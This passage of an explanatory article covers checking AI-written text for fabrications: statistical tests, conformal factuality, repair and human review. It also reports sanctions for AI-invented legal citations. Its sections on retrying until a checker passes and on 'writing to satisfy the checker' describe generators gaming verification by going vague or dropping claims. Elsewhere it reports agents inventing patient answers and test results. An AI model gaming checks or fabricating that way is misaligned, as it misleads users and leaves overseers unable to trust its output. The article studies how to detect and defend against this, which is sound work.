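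Written exemptions reduce false alarms. A judge prompt for FACTS Grounding exempts sentences that need no source, such as opinions, greetings, questions and disclaimers, and it permits world knowledge only if it is "truly trivial". However, a fabrication can pass as an opinion. "The new product seems to have pleased customers" sounds like an opinion, but it presupposes a product that the source memo never mentions. Whoever runs the check should write the exemptions down beforehand, or people will invent them to accept a document they like. GauntletScore's reports list the opinions and forecasts that the system did not score, so readers can see what was not checked.

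**A stored passage for every accepted claim** mainly lowers misses. If the checker has to name the passage that supports a claim, a program can confirm that the passage exists, and a reviewer can look at acceptances as well as flags. Jacovi and colleagues compared prompts that asked for one verdict on the whole response with prompts that asked for a verdict and an excerpt for each sentence:

| Judge | Ungrounded responses missed, whole response | Ungrounded responses missed, sentence by sentence | Grounded responses wrongly failed, before and after |
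|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94% | 32% | 1%, 17% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 95% | 56% | 4%, 5% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 73% | 34% | 7%, 35% |

These are old models, and the sentence-level prompt also told them to be very strict, so the better results can't all be attributed to the excerpts. Still, every judge missed most of the bad responses when it gave a single verdict on the whole response. The record needs to allow several passages per claim, because a total like 250 is the sum of three cells in the sales table, and no single cell supports it.

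The judge should check the text against the passage the generator worked from, where that is known. With their largest judge, Bhattacharjee and colleagues got an F1 score (which penalizes both missed cases and wrong verdicts) of 0.614 using the original passage and 0.590 using one that a search retrieved afterwards. With their smallest judge, the retrieved passage did slightly better, so the gain in accuracy is modest. The stronger reason to store the original passage is that someone can check the verdict later.

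### Courts already apply rules of this form

In September 2026, the federal appeals court for the Tenth Circuit proposed a rule for filings prepared with generative AI. According to Hobbs and Hinson, a person would first have to review the filing and verify its cited authorities, quotations and citations. The duty covers all of them, so getting 97 percent right would not satisfy it.

Courts have followed the same logic, sanctioning attorneys for as little as one fabricated citation. Hobbs and Hinson mention a California appeals court that fined an attorney $5,000 for citing one case that does not exist. In *Wadsworth v. Walmart* (2025), a federal court sanctioned three attorneys after eight of nine citations from their firm's AI tool turned out to be fictitious.

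Zero tolerance is far more practical for citations than for claims in general. A lawyer who looks up a real case will nearly always find it, so false alarms are rare, and a filing has fewer citations than claims. With 30 citations and a false alarm rate of 0.1 percent per citation, 97 percent of faithful filings would pass. Checking that a decision supports what the filing attributes to it is harder, and has the same error rates as ordinary support judgements.

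### The objection that not all fabrications matter equally

A zero-tolerance rule rejects a document for an invented adjective just as it does for an invented dose. Allaf and Ozcan give this objection some numbers. They sorted hallucinations by what a clinician acting on them might do:

| Tier | Example | Share of 500 responses |
|---|---|---|
| Clinical: could change treatment | A treatment protocol that does not exist | 13.0% |
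| Operational: could waste time or money | A bracket system that does not exist | 19.6% |
| Epistemic: makes checking harder | A citation that nobody can trace | 84.0% |

A response can fall into several tiers. A rule that rejected every response with a hallucination would accept 51 of the 500, while one that rejected only responses in the clinical tier would accept 435. The models' overall hallucination rates ranged from 73 to 100 percent, but their clinical rates ranged only from 10 to 16 percent, and no two models differed significantly in that tier.

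The sevenfold gap won't carry over directly to reports written from source data, because the models answered from memory and 45 of the 100 questions contained a made-up element meant to mislead them. The coding rules also confined the clinical tier almost entirely to those 45 questions. Allaf and Ozcan defined the tiers themselves and describe them as exploratory. Even so, most of what a strict checker flags may be minor.

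How serious a fabrication is depends on how the document will be used. An untraceable citation belongs to the mildest tier in orthodontics but can cost $5,000 in a court filing. No single scale works for both, so before the gate runs, each user has to decide which fabrications are serious.

Classifying claims by type is also safer than judging each fabrication after the checker finds it. A program or a person can recognize a dose, a diagnosis or a quotation without knowing whether the source supports it. Deciding afterwards whether a fabrication is harmless requires a new judgement each time, often by someone who wants to release the document.

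Suppose zero tolerance applies only to a serious class of claims, which makes up 10 of the 40. With the original checker, 31 percent of faithful documents would pass instead of 0.9 percent, and about 7 percent of accepted documents would contain a serious unsupported claim. The rule would not cover the other 30 claims, and at least one of them would be unsupported in about 45 percent of documents. That may be acceptable for an internal sales commentary if the serious class covers the figures and the causes, but not for a text that someone will quote line by line.

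Flags on minor claims are still useful under such a rule. If fabrications cluster, a document with one harmless fabrication is more likely than average to contain a serious one. A confirmed flag on a minor claim is therefore a good reason to send the document's serious claims to the stronger reader, including those the checker accepted.

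## Testing whether a system meets a zero-fabrication standard

A zero-tolerance rule applies to the release of each document individually and doesn't measure how often the system releases documents that contain fabrications. Testers can estimate that rate by drawing a random sample of released documents, having a careful reader compare each one with its source data, and calculating the share that contain a fabrication.

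The reader who looks for fabrications in the released documents can't be the same checker that approved them for release. That checker has already passed every one of these documents, so running it again would find little or nothing, even if it had missed many fabrications.

### What a clean sample proves

Suppose the reader goes through 60 documents and finds no fabrication. If a share p of all released documents contain one, and the sampled documents are independent, the chance of a clean sample of n documents is

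P(no failures) = (1 − p)ⁿ

If p were 10 percent, 60 clean documents would turn up only 0.2 percent of the time, so testers can practically rule out a rate that high. If p were 2 percent, they would turn up 30 percent of the time, so 2 percent remains quite possible. By convention, the 95 percent upper limit is the rate at which a clean sample has a 5 percent chance. Setting the formula equal to 0.05 and solving for p gives

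p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The approximation works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very close to −3. After 60 clean documents, the true fabrication rate could still be as high as about 5 percent. Showing that the rate is no higher than 1 percent takes 299 clean documents, and showing that it is no higher than 0.1 percent takes 2,995.

Doctors know this as the rule of three. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, an article written mainly for surgeons, credits the rule to a 1983 paper by the statistician Hanley. It warns against assuming that a technique is safe because nothing has gone wrong so far.

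Only independent cases count towards n. Eliav's 5,760 answers without a fabrication would put the upper limit at 0.05 percent if they were independent. But they came from only 120 questions, and if each question either always causes a fabrication or never does, the limit is 2.5 percent. Similarly, 300 reports on three sales tables are a much smaller test than 300 reports on 300 tables.

The upper limit is also a poor forecast. After 60 clean documents, a team that planned for a 5 percent rate would expect 500 contaminated documents in the next 10,000. A Bayesian calculation that initially treats all rates as equally likely gives about 160, and another common "neutral" starting point gives about 80. Winkler, Smith and Fryback, in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, warn that cautious limits can have the opposite of their intended effect in later calculations, and that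 neutral starting points can give conflicting results when the count is zero. They recommend starting from what is already known, which here could include how often the generator fabricates and how much the gate misses.

### Correcting for a reader who misses fabrications

The formula holds only if the reader finds every fabrication. If the reader catches only a share s of the contaminated documents, a document fails the test with probability ps instead of p, so testers have to divide the upper limit by s. The last column uses a catch rate of 67 percent, as in the calculations for the zero-tolerance rule.

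| Clean documents | Upper limit, perfect reader | Upper limit, 67% catch rate |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 4.9% | 7.3% |
| 299 | 1.0% | 1.5% |
| 446 | 0.67% | 1.0% |
| 2,995 | 0.10% | 0.15% |

Strictly, s is the chance of catching a contaminated document. This is higher than the chance of catching any one fabrication if such documents tend to contain several.

A reader who raises false alarms will almost never report 299 clean documents in a row. A second reader can confirm each flag before it counts as a failure, but will sometimes clear a real fabrication, so s has to describe the two readers together.

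### The same problem in factories

Manufacturers have long used this kind of test, called acceptance sampling, on batches of goods. According to NIST's *What is Acceptance Sampling?*, Dodge and Romig popularized the method, and the US military first applied it to bullets during the Second World War. Testing every bullet would have left none to ship, so the military tested a sample to reduce the risk of sending faulty ones into battle.

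A basic sampling plan sets how many items to inspect and how many defects to allow among them before rejecting the batch. The second number, called the acceptance number, is zero in every plan in Squeglia's *Zero Acceptance Number Sampling Plans*. These plans were meant to protect buyers at least as well as an older military standard, with less inspection.

Allowing no defects makes a smaller sample possible, but it also rejects more good batches. *Attribute Sampling Plans*, a textbook chapter, includes a plan for batches of 1,000 that inspects 134 items and allows three defects. It accepts 97 percent of batches with 1 percent defective items and 8 percent of batches with 5 percent. Inspecting 49 items and allowing no defects would protect the buyer about as well, but it would accept only about 60 percent of the batches with 1 percent defective items.

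A generator with a true fabrication rate of 0.2 percent, a fifth of the 1 percent limit, will still fail a 299-document test, which allows no failures, 45 percent of the time. Allowing one failure means reading 473 documents to establish the same limit, but the generator would then fail only 24 percent of the time. Testers have to choose between these plans before they start, and they have to report every attempt. A system whose true rate is exactly 1 percent has a 5 percent chance of passing the 299-document test, so a team that retests it on new documents has a 64 percent chance of at least one pass in 20 attempts.

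A factory batch consists of items made under uniform conditions. Changing a text generator's model, prompt or type of source data therefore starts a new batch, and the old test result does not apply to it.

### Seeded fabrications

Testers can't measure a reader's catch rate on ordinary documents, because nobody knows how many fabrications those documents contain. They instead plant fabrications by altering claims so that the source no longer supports them, then count how many the reader flags. Someone has to confirm that each altered claim is unsupported, but this is much less work than checking a document from scratch. The test set also needs unaltered claims, because otherwise a reader who flagged everything would get a perfect score.

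The planted errors should resemble the generator's own. *DeepFact*, which tests checkers on long AI-written research reports, sorted real errors in such reports into types and then imitated them. In a report on soil bacteria, it swapped the papers credited with two findings and changed the frequency of a resistance gene from about one per 1,000 bacterial cells to one in 300. In a report on language learning, it changed "among the factors" to "the primary factor". In the sales commentary, a tester could attribute the North's 120 to the South, or write that the West's sales fell because the office moved.

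Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?*, added a plausibility test. They had a model rewrite true claims as errors it might plausibly make, then asked it whether it could have produced each error itself. If the answer was no, they generated a new error.

The number of fabrications to seed depends on what testers want to show. If a reader catches 67 out of 100, the true catch rate could reasonably be from 57 to 75 percent. Assuming 57 percent instead of 67 raises the upper limit on the fabrication rate after 299 clean documents from 1.5 to 1.7 percent, so 100 seeded fabrications are enough for a rough correction. Showing that a reader catches at least 99 percent takes 299 seeded fabrications with none missed, by the same zero-failure calculation used for clean documents. But this result covers only the overall catch rate. If 20 of the 299 are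 invented causes, a reader who catches all 20 could still have a true miss rate of up to 14 percent on invented causes.

Planted fabrications may be easier to catch than natural ones. Changing a number creates a contradiction that a reader can find by checking one passage of the source, while many natural fabrications add something that isn't in the source at all. An altered sentence may also clash with the text around it, whereas a generator writes the rest of the paragraph to fit the fabrication. A checker has already missed the fabrications in released documents, so the easiest ones to catch are probably gone. If a reader caught 90 percent of planted fabrications but only 60 percent of natural ones, testers would calculate a limit of 1.1 percent when the correct figure was 1.7 percent.

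The bias could also go the other way, since testers can plant errors that are subtler than most natural ones. The test set in *DeepFact* contains 120 planted errors, and 27 percent of the other claims also turned out to be unsupported. The paper doesn't report separate catch rates for planted and natural errors, which could have helped to settle this.

Two readers can estimate their catch rates from natural errors by separately checking the same unaltered documents. Suppose the first finds 20 fabrications, the second finds 15, and 12 are on both lists. The first reader caught 12 of the second reader's 15, so the first reader's estimated catch rate is 80 percent. The estimate will be too high if both tend to miss the same subtle errors.

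### How reliable is one expert reading?

Many tests assume that a person's verdict is correct. *DeepFact* tested this assumption by hiding claims with known answers among those specialists were checking.

The specialists were PhD students with first-author publications in fields such as public health, education and control theory. Each wrote six research questions in their specialty. AI research tools wrote reports on these questions, and the student chose the three they felt most confident about checking. The researchers sampled 40 claims per report, favouring those that were central to the report or that an automatic checker had marked as doubtful. The final test set has 621 claims, including 143 with known answers (the 120 planted errors and 23 supported claims). The students knew that they had to pass hidden tests to receive full pay.

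The specialists, working alone, judged 60.8 percent of the hidden claims correctly. Someone who flagged every claim would have scored 84 percent, because most of the claims were false. The specialists caught between 53 and 73 percent of the planted errors, depending on how many of the 23 supported claims they got right. This range counts any verdict of "unsupported" on a planted error as a catch.

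In the next stage, a checker submitted verdicts and evidence. Where it disagreed with the recorded verdict, the specialist decided whose evidence was stronger. This happened three times, with a stronger checker each time. (The paper speaks of four rounds because it includes the unassisted reading.)

| Stage | Correct, out of 143 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Specialists alone | 87 | 60.8% |
| After auditing SmolAgents (GPT-4.1) | 115 | 80.4% |
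| After auditing DeepFact-Eval (GPT-4.1) | 122 | 85.3% |
| After auditing DeepFact-Eval (GPT-5) | 130 | 90.9% |

Some of this gain could have come from looking at the claims again, but the first audit suggests that the evidence mattered more. The specialists corrected their verdicts on 32 of the 40 claims where only they had been wrong, but on none of the 16 where the checker was wrong too. They didn't just defer to the checker, because they changed their verdict on only 4 of the 23 claims where they had been right and it was wrong. The known answers also seem sound, because the specialists agreed with 99.3 percent of them after seeing how the researchers had made them.

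Checking these reports was harder than comparing a text with fixed source data, because the specialists had to search the scientific literature and a single claim could take hours. A nurse comparing a note with a patient's chart will probably catch more. Still, a test that relies on one human reader needs its own planted fabrications to measure that reader's catch rate, because the upper limit on the fabrication rate has to be divided by it. If a reader with the specialists' catch rate of 53 to 73 percent found nothing in 299 documents, the upper limit would be between 1.4 and 1.9 percent.

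The audits took about a third of the specialists' total time, so having people review a checker's evidence is a fairly quick way to improve their labels. But an audit covers only disagreements, so any error that the reader and the checker share stays in the record. An audit can also favour the checkers used in it. DeepFact-Eval with GPT-5 scored 87.2 percent on the finished benchmark, but some of the benchmark's labels came from DeepFact-Eval's own proposals.

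### Conformal factuality

The tests above measure a system as it is. Conformal factuality, which Mohri and Hashimoto (2024), in *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees*, introduced, adjusts the output to meet a chosen rate. It works in five steps:

1. Collect n example outputs in which people have labelled every claim as correct or incorrect.
2. Score each claim for how likely it is to be correct.
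3. For each example, find the lowest threshold above which every claim is correct.
4. Sort these n thresholds from lowest to highest and take the one in position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. Here α is the acceptable share of outputs with an error.
5. Delete every claim in a new output that scores below this threshold.

In the made-up scores for the sales commentary, the highest score for a fabrication was 0.74. The threshold would therefore be just above 0.74, which would also delete a supported claim that scored 0.70.

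The method guarantees that

P(every remaining claim is correct) ≥ 1 − α

With 50 examples and an α of 10 percent, the method uses the 46th-lowest threshold. If the examples and the new output are exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information, the new output's own safe threshold is equally likely to fall in any of the 51 positions among theirs. The chance that it is no higher than the 46th is therefore 46/51, or 90.2 percent. The guarantee holds even with bad scores, but the method then has to delete more claims, and an output with no claims left counts as correct.

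With n examples, the smallest possible α is 1/(n + 1). Fifty examples can therefore support a guarantee of at most 98 percent, and a 99 percent guarantee requires at least 99 examples. With exactly 99, the method has to use the strictest of their thresholds.

Mohri and Hashimoto labelled 50 GPT-4 outputs for each of three tasks, after finding extensive errors in labels that crowd workers had made for earlier studies. They scored each claim by how often it reappeared when GPT-4 answered the same question again, and removed low-scoring claims. For short biographies, the share of fully correct outputs rose from about 25 to about 80 percent, with about half of the claims removed. For general questions and mathematics, it rose by about 15 points, with a quarter of the claims removed for general questions and a tenth for mathematics. The labellers checked claims by searching the web, but the method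 works with any definition of "correct", including support by a source. Its guarantee depends on the labels being right, so it doesn't cover types of fabrication that the labellers miss.

The probability is an average over cases and over possible sets of examples. When Mohri and Hashimoto repeatedly split their data in half, setting the threshold on one half and testing it on the other, the share of correct outputs had a standard deviation of about 9 points. Ye, Pan and Li (2026), in *Conditional Factuality Controlled LLMs with Generalization Certificates via Conformal Sampling*, note that a single threshold can be too lenient for hard prompts and too strict for easy ones. A system could meet a 90 percent target overall and still fall well short on the hardest reports.

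### When new cases differ from the examples

The guarantee can fail when the mix of requests changes. In *CoFact*, Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) simulated several such changes with a target of 90 percent. They compared the standard method, a method that aims to meet the target in every subgroup, and their own method, which gives more weight to labelled examples that resemble recent requests.

| Method | Medical answers: fully correct | Medical answers: claims kept | Biographies: fully correct | Biographies: claims kept |
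|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 81–83% | 91% | 88% | 78% |
| By subgroup | 94–95% | 36–40% | 72–73% | 91% |
| Reweighted | 89–90% | 71–72% | 90% | 75% |

The standard method's error rate on medical answers was nearly twice the allowed rate. Reweighting brought it almost back to the target without new labels, but deleted about a fifth of the claims the standard method had kept. On real user prompts in date order, reweighting also missed the target until it had processed enough new requests to adapt. Reweighting assumes that the labelled examples include some cases like the new ones, and that a given output is as likely to be correct as before.

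*Conformal Prediction Adaptive to Unknown Subpopulation Shifts* (2025) reports a milder result from its test on detecting hallucinations. When the mix of cases changed, the standard method stayed roughly on target, but its results varied more than those of an adapted version.

Replacing the generator can also break the guarantee. Chen and colleagues set thresholds using GPT-4's claims and applied them to the output of Qwen3-4B, a small open-weight model that had reference texts. The share of fully correct outputs could fall below the target, especially when the target was high, and the drop was largest in mathematics. Some scoring methods still met the target, but using them deleted many more correct claims.

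Replacing 10, 25 or 50 percent of the true claims in the test outputs with plausible errors sharply reduced the share of fully correct outputs. Planting enough errors of the same kind in the labelled examples brought that share back to the target. But this made the threshold so strict that many more outputs were empty, because the scores couldn't separate the planted errors from the true claims.

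Even where the guarantee holds, deleting claims can leave an answer incomplete or unhelpful because claims often depend on each other. *Conformal Language Modeling via Posterior Sampling* (2026) therefore calibrates how the model samples its answers instead of deleting claims afterwards.

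## What to do with text that fails: repair, deletion and human review

The generator can be asked to correct a claim flagged as unsupported, and this can work well if the source data contains the right answer. If it doesn't, the generator has nothing to base a correction on, and it is usually best to delete the claim.

### Five options for the invented praise

Once a checker has flagged "Customers praised the new product" in the sales example, there are five things to do with it.

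| Option | What happens to the sentence | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Delete the claim | It disappears | If the flag was a false alarm, the reader loses a supported claim |
| Have the generator revise it, with the table and memo shown | The generator should drop it | The generator may soften the wording and keep the invention |
| Write the whole text again | It may not come back | A new fabrication may appear somewhere else |
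| Refuse to release the text | The reader gets no commentary | The five supported claims are lost too |
| Send it to a person | Someone looks for evidence of the praise | It takes time, and the person may approve it without looking |

Deletion has to cover both the praise and the product, and it can leave behind text that refers to what was deleted. If the next sentence began "This enthusiasm", it would have to be deleted too, so the checker should reread the whole text after any edit.

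The other fabrication in the example is the word "after" in "West fell after the office moved in March". Revising this sentence is better than deleting it, because deletion would also remove two supported claims. A generator can keep both by writing "West fell, and the office moved in March".

Only a human reviewer can find the missing evidence. If the company has a customer survey, for example, the reviewer can add it to the source data and rerun the check, and the sentence may then pass legitimately. Refusal makes most sense as a last resort after a set number of failed repairs.

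### How well revision works

*LongSumEval* (Nguyen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested revision in which the generator sees evidence from the source. A model wrote questions about the facts in a summary and answered each one twice, once from the summary and once from the source. Where the answers differed, the generator received the question with the source's answer and revised the summary.

Among summaries that had scored poorly for consistency with the source, scores rose by 28 to 47 percent after revision, depending on the dataset. For patents, the score rose from 0.58 to 0.86 on a scale from 0 to 1. These figures probably overstate the improvement. The system that supplied the feedback also scored the revisions, so errors it couldn't detect didn't lower the score. Some summaries will also have scored low partly because of an unlucky choice of questions, and these would have tended to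 score higher on a second measurement even without revision.

When the generator revised all the summaries, good and bad, consistency rose by at most 6.7 percent, and on scientific papers it fell by 5.9 percent. The method also asks the generator to add important information that the summary left out, and these additions may have introduced new errors.

More cautious repair can instead leave most errors in place. In *Cross-platform epistemic verification for improving factual reliability in AI-generated news summarization*, Xie and Ni (2026) had two models judge each claim in a news summary, and changed only the wording of claims that the models, on average, judged contradicted. The system left all 43 faithful summaries untouched. The other 57 each contained a planted error, and the system left most of those errors in. A separate model scored how far each summary agreed with a correct version.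 The average for the faulty summaries rose only from 21 to 25 out of 100, while faithful summaries scored 84. Fully correcting three or four of the 57 would produce about the same gain. When a different model handled the edits, the system changed none of the 100 summaries.

### Correcting web addresses

Web addresses are good candidates for automatic repair because a program can test each one. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch, 2026) measured the problem in ten models and research agents, all older than today's best. Between 5 and 18 percent of the URLs these systems cited did not open. The paper counted a dead URL as hallucinated if the Wayback Machine, a public archive of web pages, had no copy of it from any date.

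By that test, 3 to 13 percent of the cited URLs had apparently never existed. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro research agent had the highest rate, 13.3 percent, and also cited the most URLs, 113 per question. OpenAI's research agent had a rate of 3.5 percent, because most of its dead links were real pages that had gone offline. The paper calls its rates lower bounds, but they could be too high, because a real page that the archive never saved also counts as hallucinated.

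Rao and colleagues then gave three models a tool that tests URLs and let them correct their own citations over several rounds while answering 435 questions.

| Model | Dead links without the tool | Dead links with the tool | Links the tool could not classify |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 16.0% | 0.6% | 19.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 6.1% | 0.1% | 10.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 4.9% | 0.8% | 20.2% |

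This is a large improvement, but the last column shows that it is less complete than it looks. The tool could not classify many links because of paywalls, timeouts and sites that block automated visitors. When the researchers opened 600 of these in a real browser, 11 percent were dead. If that share holds for each model, another 1 to 2 percent of all links were dead, which is more than the tool had found. A more detailed breakdown in the paper lists 1.8 percent of GPT-5.1's links as probably hallucinated, which is hard to reconcile with 0.6 percent. The higher figure may include links that the model proposed and later dropped.

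The loop also depends on the model acting on the results. In an earlier trial, the smaller GPT-5 nano called the tool but kept proposing URLs that the tool had already flagged. Forty-eight hallucinated URLs persisted, some through as many as 14 rounds, and 7.5 percent of the links in the final answers were dead. A program that deletes dead links itself would keep them out of the answers, but the claims would then have no citation.

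A working link may not support the claim beside it. A model could replace a dead link with any working page on the same subject, and the tool would accept it. This might leave readers worse off, because with a dead link they can at least see that something is wrong. Each replacement therefore needs a check that the page supports the claim.

### A filter for invented patient answers

A filter removes or blocks flagged material without asking for a revision. In *Benchmarking large language model-based agent systems for clinical decision tasks*, Liu, Carrero and colleagues (2026) tested one in simulated consultations. An agent system called OpenManus, running on Meta's Llama 4, played the doctor. It sometimes asked the patient a question and then assumed the answer, or made up the result of a test it had never requested. A second step, also running on Llama 4, filtered OpenManus's messages to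 the patient.

People who compared the system's reasoning with the patient records found 728 fabrications in 214 cases. The filter blocked 532 of them (73 percent), but the other 196 affected 149 cases, about 70 percent of the total. When cases average 3.4 fabrications each, a filter with that block rate will still miss at least one in most cases.

The catch rate is also less certain than it appears from the counts. The reviewers marked an invention as blocked if the doctor's words to the patient didn't treat it as fact, which could happen because the filter removed it or because the system never repeated it. They assumed every other invention had affected the diagnosis. Diagnoses were about as accurate in affected cases as in unaffected ones, but this is weak evidence that the inventions were harmless, because the original system got only 48 percent right overall.

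Changing the prompts helped more than improving the filter. A version with stricter instructions, worked examples and more encouragement to look things up produced 461 fabrications, of which 94 got through. If the filter had still blocked only 73 percent, about 124 would have got through. The paper's abstract gives the share of hallucinations filtered as 89.9 percent, but that figure combines the effects of the filter, the prompts and the examples.

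### Retrying until something passes

The simplest way to connect a generator to a checker is to have the generator rewrite the text until the checker accepts it. This undermines even a fairly good checker. Suppose the memo gives no reason for the fall in the West, and the generator invents one in every draft. If the checker misses a third of fabrications and each attempt is independent, the chance that a fabrication gets through within k attempts is

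P(a fabrication passes) = 1 − (2/3)ᵏ

That is 33 percent for one attempt, 70 percent for three and 87 percent for five.

Retries do the most harm on reports where the generator fabricates most often. Suppose that 90 of 100 reports are easy and 10 are hard. The generator fabricates something in one in ten drafts of an easy report and in every draft of a hard one. The checker again misses a third of the drafts that contain a fabrication and, for simplicity, never flags a draft without one.

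| Attempts allowed | Reports accepted | Accepted reports with a fabrication |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 87 | 7% |
| 3 | 97 | 11% |
| No limit | 100 | 13% |

The gate rejects most of the hard reports when each gets only one attempt. With unlimited attempts, it eventually accepts all of them, and every one contains a fabrication, even though the rising acceptance rate looks like an improvement.

Real attempts aren't independent. A checker that reliably detects an invented cause will catch it however often the generator repeats it, so three attempts may be no worse than one. But if the generator receives the flags and rewords the claim each time, each new wording is another chance for the checker to miss it.

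Limiting revisions to one or two, then deleting the text or having a person decide, removes most of this risk. A final check by a different model not used in the loop also helps. If that model also misses a third of fabrications, independently of the first, the chance that a fabrication passes within three attempts falls from 70 percent to about 23 percent, provided that failing the final check ends the process and doesn't start another round. The log should record how many attempts each text needed, so that reviewers can look harder at those that needed the most.

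### Writing to satisfy the checker

A generator can also avoid flags by making fewer claims, or vaguer ones. "Sales developed well this year" is harder to flag than "Sales rose 4% to 250", but it is much less useful.

Experiments with revision show signs of this, though none of them isolates the cause. In VERITYGATE, two of the three models had fewer verified claims per explanation after repair. The URL experiment shows a much bigger drop. In the main survey by Rao and colleagues, GPT-5.1 cited an average of 46.4 URLs per question, compared with 11.1 when it had the testing tool. Claude's average fell from 28.3 to 18.4 and Gemini's from 10.7 to 9.7. The run with the tool used only a fifth of the questions and a different setup, so the tool may not be the whole reason. Still, GPT-5.1 went from about 42 working links per question to about 9, a loss that isn't visible in its lower failure rate.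 Whether readers lost anything depends on what the missing links supported.

*PAVE* (Huang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) had GPT-4o mini break retrieved text into short facts, score its draft answer against them, and revise the draft if the score was low. On 100 factual questions, this corrected 23 of the 25 errors made by a simpler version that scored drafts against the retrieved text itself, and it introduced one new error. The median answer shrank from 71 tokens to 2, the same as the median reference answer. That length is ideal for a question about a name or a date, but the same tendency could reduce a sales commentary to "Sales rose" and remove detail the reader needs.

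None of these studies trained a generator against a checker. Training would probably have a stronger effect than a round or two of revision, because it would reward, over many thousands of examples, whatever style of writing the checker flags least.

The simplest safeguard is to count the supported claims in each text as well as the unsupported ones. Another is the coverage score from *LongSumEval*. A model writes 6 to 12 questions about the most important information in the source, then tries to answer them from the summary alone, and the score is the share it can answer. For the sales table, the questions might include "How much did sales rise?" and "Which region led?", neither of which can be answered from "Sales developed well".

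But coverage scores are only a rough guide. Nguyen and colleagues compared them with human ratings using a rank correlation, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relationship. With the larger of their two models, the correlation was 0.74 for patents but only 0.26 for Reddit posts. A dozen questions will also miss many lost details in a long report.

People also write to satisfy a checker. In January 2026, the defendants in a Delaware case told the court that the plaintiffs' brief contained fabricated quotations and invented legal propositions. According to Brinsa's *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case*, the plaintiffs' lawyer admitted the next day that he had revised the brief with an AI tool, and he filed a correction that removed the quotation marks but left the inaccurate descriptions of the cases in place. An exact-match check on quotations would have passed the new version because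 the invented quotations were no longer marked as quotations. The judge ordered the lawyer to pay $2,500 personally.

### What reviewers miss

Human review of flagged text is only as reliable as the reviewer. In *DeepFact*, even specialists missed between a quarter and a half of the planted errors when they worked alone.

Showing reviewers the evidence helps, but less than one might hope. In *Catch Me if You Search* (Nahar, Lee and colleagues, 2025), 560 people rated the accuracy of AI-written answers to general questions on a scale from 1 to 5. Some answers were accurate, and others contained minor or major fabrications. One group saw only the answers, a second also saw three search results for each question, and a third had to run a search themselves.

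| Group | Accurate answers | Minor fabrications | Major fabrications |
|---|---|---|---|
| No search results | 3.98 | 3.66 | 3.01 |
| Search results displayed | 3.99 | 3.37 | 2.65 |
| Own search | 4.16 | 3.42 | 2.63 |

Showing people the search results roughly doubled the gap between their ratings of accurate answers and of answers with minor fabrications, from 0.32 to 0.62 points. But they still rated the answers with minor fabrications well above the middle of the scale, even though about nine in ten searches had found a correct answer. People who searched for themselves trusted accurate answers more and were more confident in their ratings of them, but they were no better at spotting fabrications than people who were shown the results.

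The participants were paid online workers with no stake in the answers, and nobody had told them which claim to doubt. A nurse or lawyer checking a specific flagged claim should do better. But a reviewer can accept a claim too easily when the displayed passage is genuine and on topic yet covers only part of the claim, like the aspirin quotation that left out when to start treatment. It is safer to show the reviewer which part of the claim the checker could not match and ask for a passage that confirms or refutes it. Reviewers should also see some claims that the checker accepted, to catch errors it missed.

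### When nobody opens the source

Lawyers in a federal case in Nevada filed a faulty correction even after their opponent had identified specific errors. Techdirt's *NCOSE Lawyers Got Caught Citing Fake Cases* (2026) quotes Judge Andrew Gordon's order. The National Center on Sexual Exploitation, a campaign group, represented a woman who was suing several brothels. A local lawyer working with the group used AI to prepare filings, and the group's own lawyers were supposed to double-check his citations. The opposing side pointed out that some cited sources did not exist, some quotations were not in the cases, and other cases did not support the argument. The group's lawyers dismissed these complaints as quibbling, and one of them later told the judge that they had not read the opposing brief.

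They eventually filed an amended motion to correct the errors. It still cited one case that does not exist and one real case that does not address the point, according to a longer extract from the order in Masnick's *ai hallucinations*. The order, as quoted, mentions only one fake case, and its wording suggests the error was left over from before, although Techdirt's headline says the corrected brief had "more fake cases".

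Both citations supported the same claim, that under Nevada law a contract made under threat is automatically void. One of the lawyers argued that the motion would stand without them. Later in the hearing, the client's new local lawyer admitted that he could find no Nevada law to support the claim. The lawyers should have deleted the claim itself, because better citations could not have repaired it. The judge struck the faulty filings and ordered the group and the local lawyer's firm to pay the other side's legal fees.

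People can also skip a required human review. In a trademark case in the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Pennsylvania, a lawyer "simply signed his name" to a brief with at least eight invented citations, without reading the cases. The judge's staff found the invented citations. The Delaware lawyer had chaired his firm's AI subcommittee, and the firm had a policy on reviewing AI output and had trained more than 200 employees. He left the citation check to a junior lawyer and a paralegal and filed the brief without verifying the citations himself.

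A signature doesn't show whether anyone compared the text with its sources. On a better form, the reviewer would enter the passage they read and what they decided for each flagged claim. This takes longer than signing, but is much harder to do without opening the source.

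## Unsupported statements missed when a long text is divided into claims

A checker can only judge the claims on its list, and in most systems a program draws up that list. If the program leaves out a fabrication, the document passes as though the fabrication had been checked. A reader might notice the omission in a three-sentence commentary, but hardly anyone would in the reports that *DeepFact* examined, which can hold hundreds of claims.

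### How a text becomes a list of claims

The usual approach goes back to FActScore (Min and colleagues, 2023). *EAVer* (Zheng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes FActScore as breaking a text into "atomic facts", each with one piece of information, and measuring the share that a reliable source supports. Splitting helps because a single sentence can contain three correct facts and one wrong one.

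Metropolitansky and Larson (2025), in *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims*, describe a more careful method called Claimify. A language model takes the text one sentence at a time, with some neighbouring sentences as context, and goes through three stages:

1. **Selection.** The model drops sentences with nothing verifiable in them and trims opinions from the rest.
2. **Disambiguation.** It works out from the context what words like "they" or "next year" refer to. If readers would probably disagree about the meaning, it drops the whole sentence, including any parts that were clear.
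3. **Decomposition.** It splits what remains into claims that make sense on their own, with any added context in square brackets.

In the sales example, "West fell after the office moved in March" should produce "[Sales in the] West fell", "The [West] office moved in March" and a third claim that the fall came after the move.

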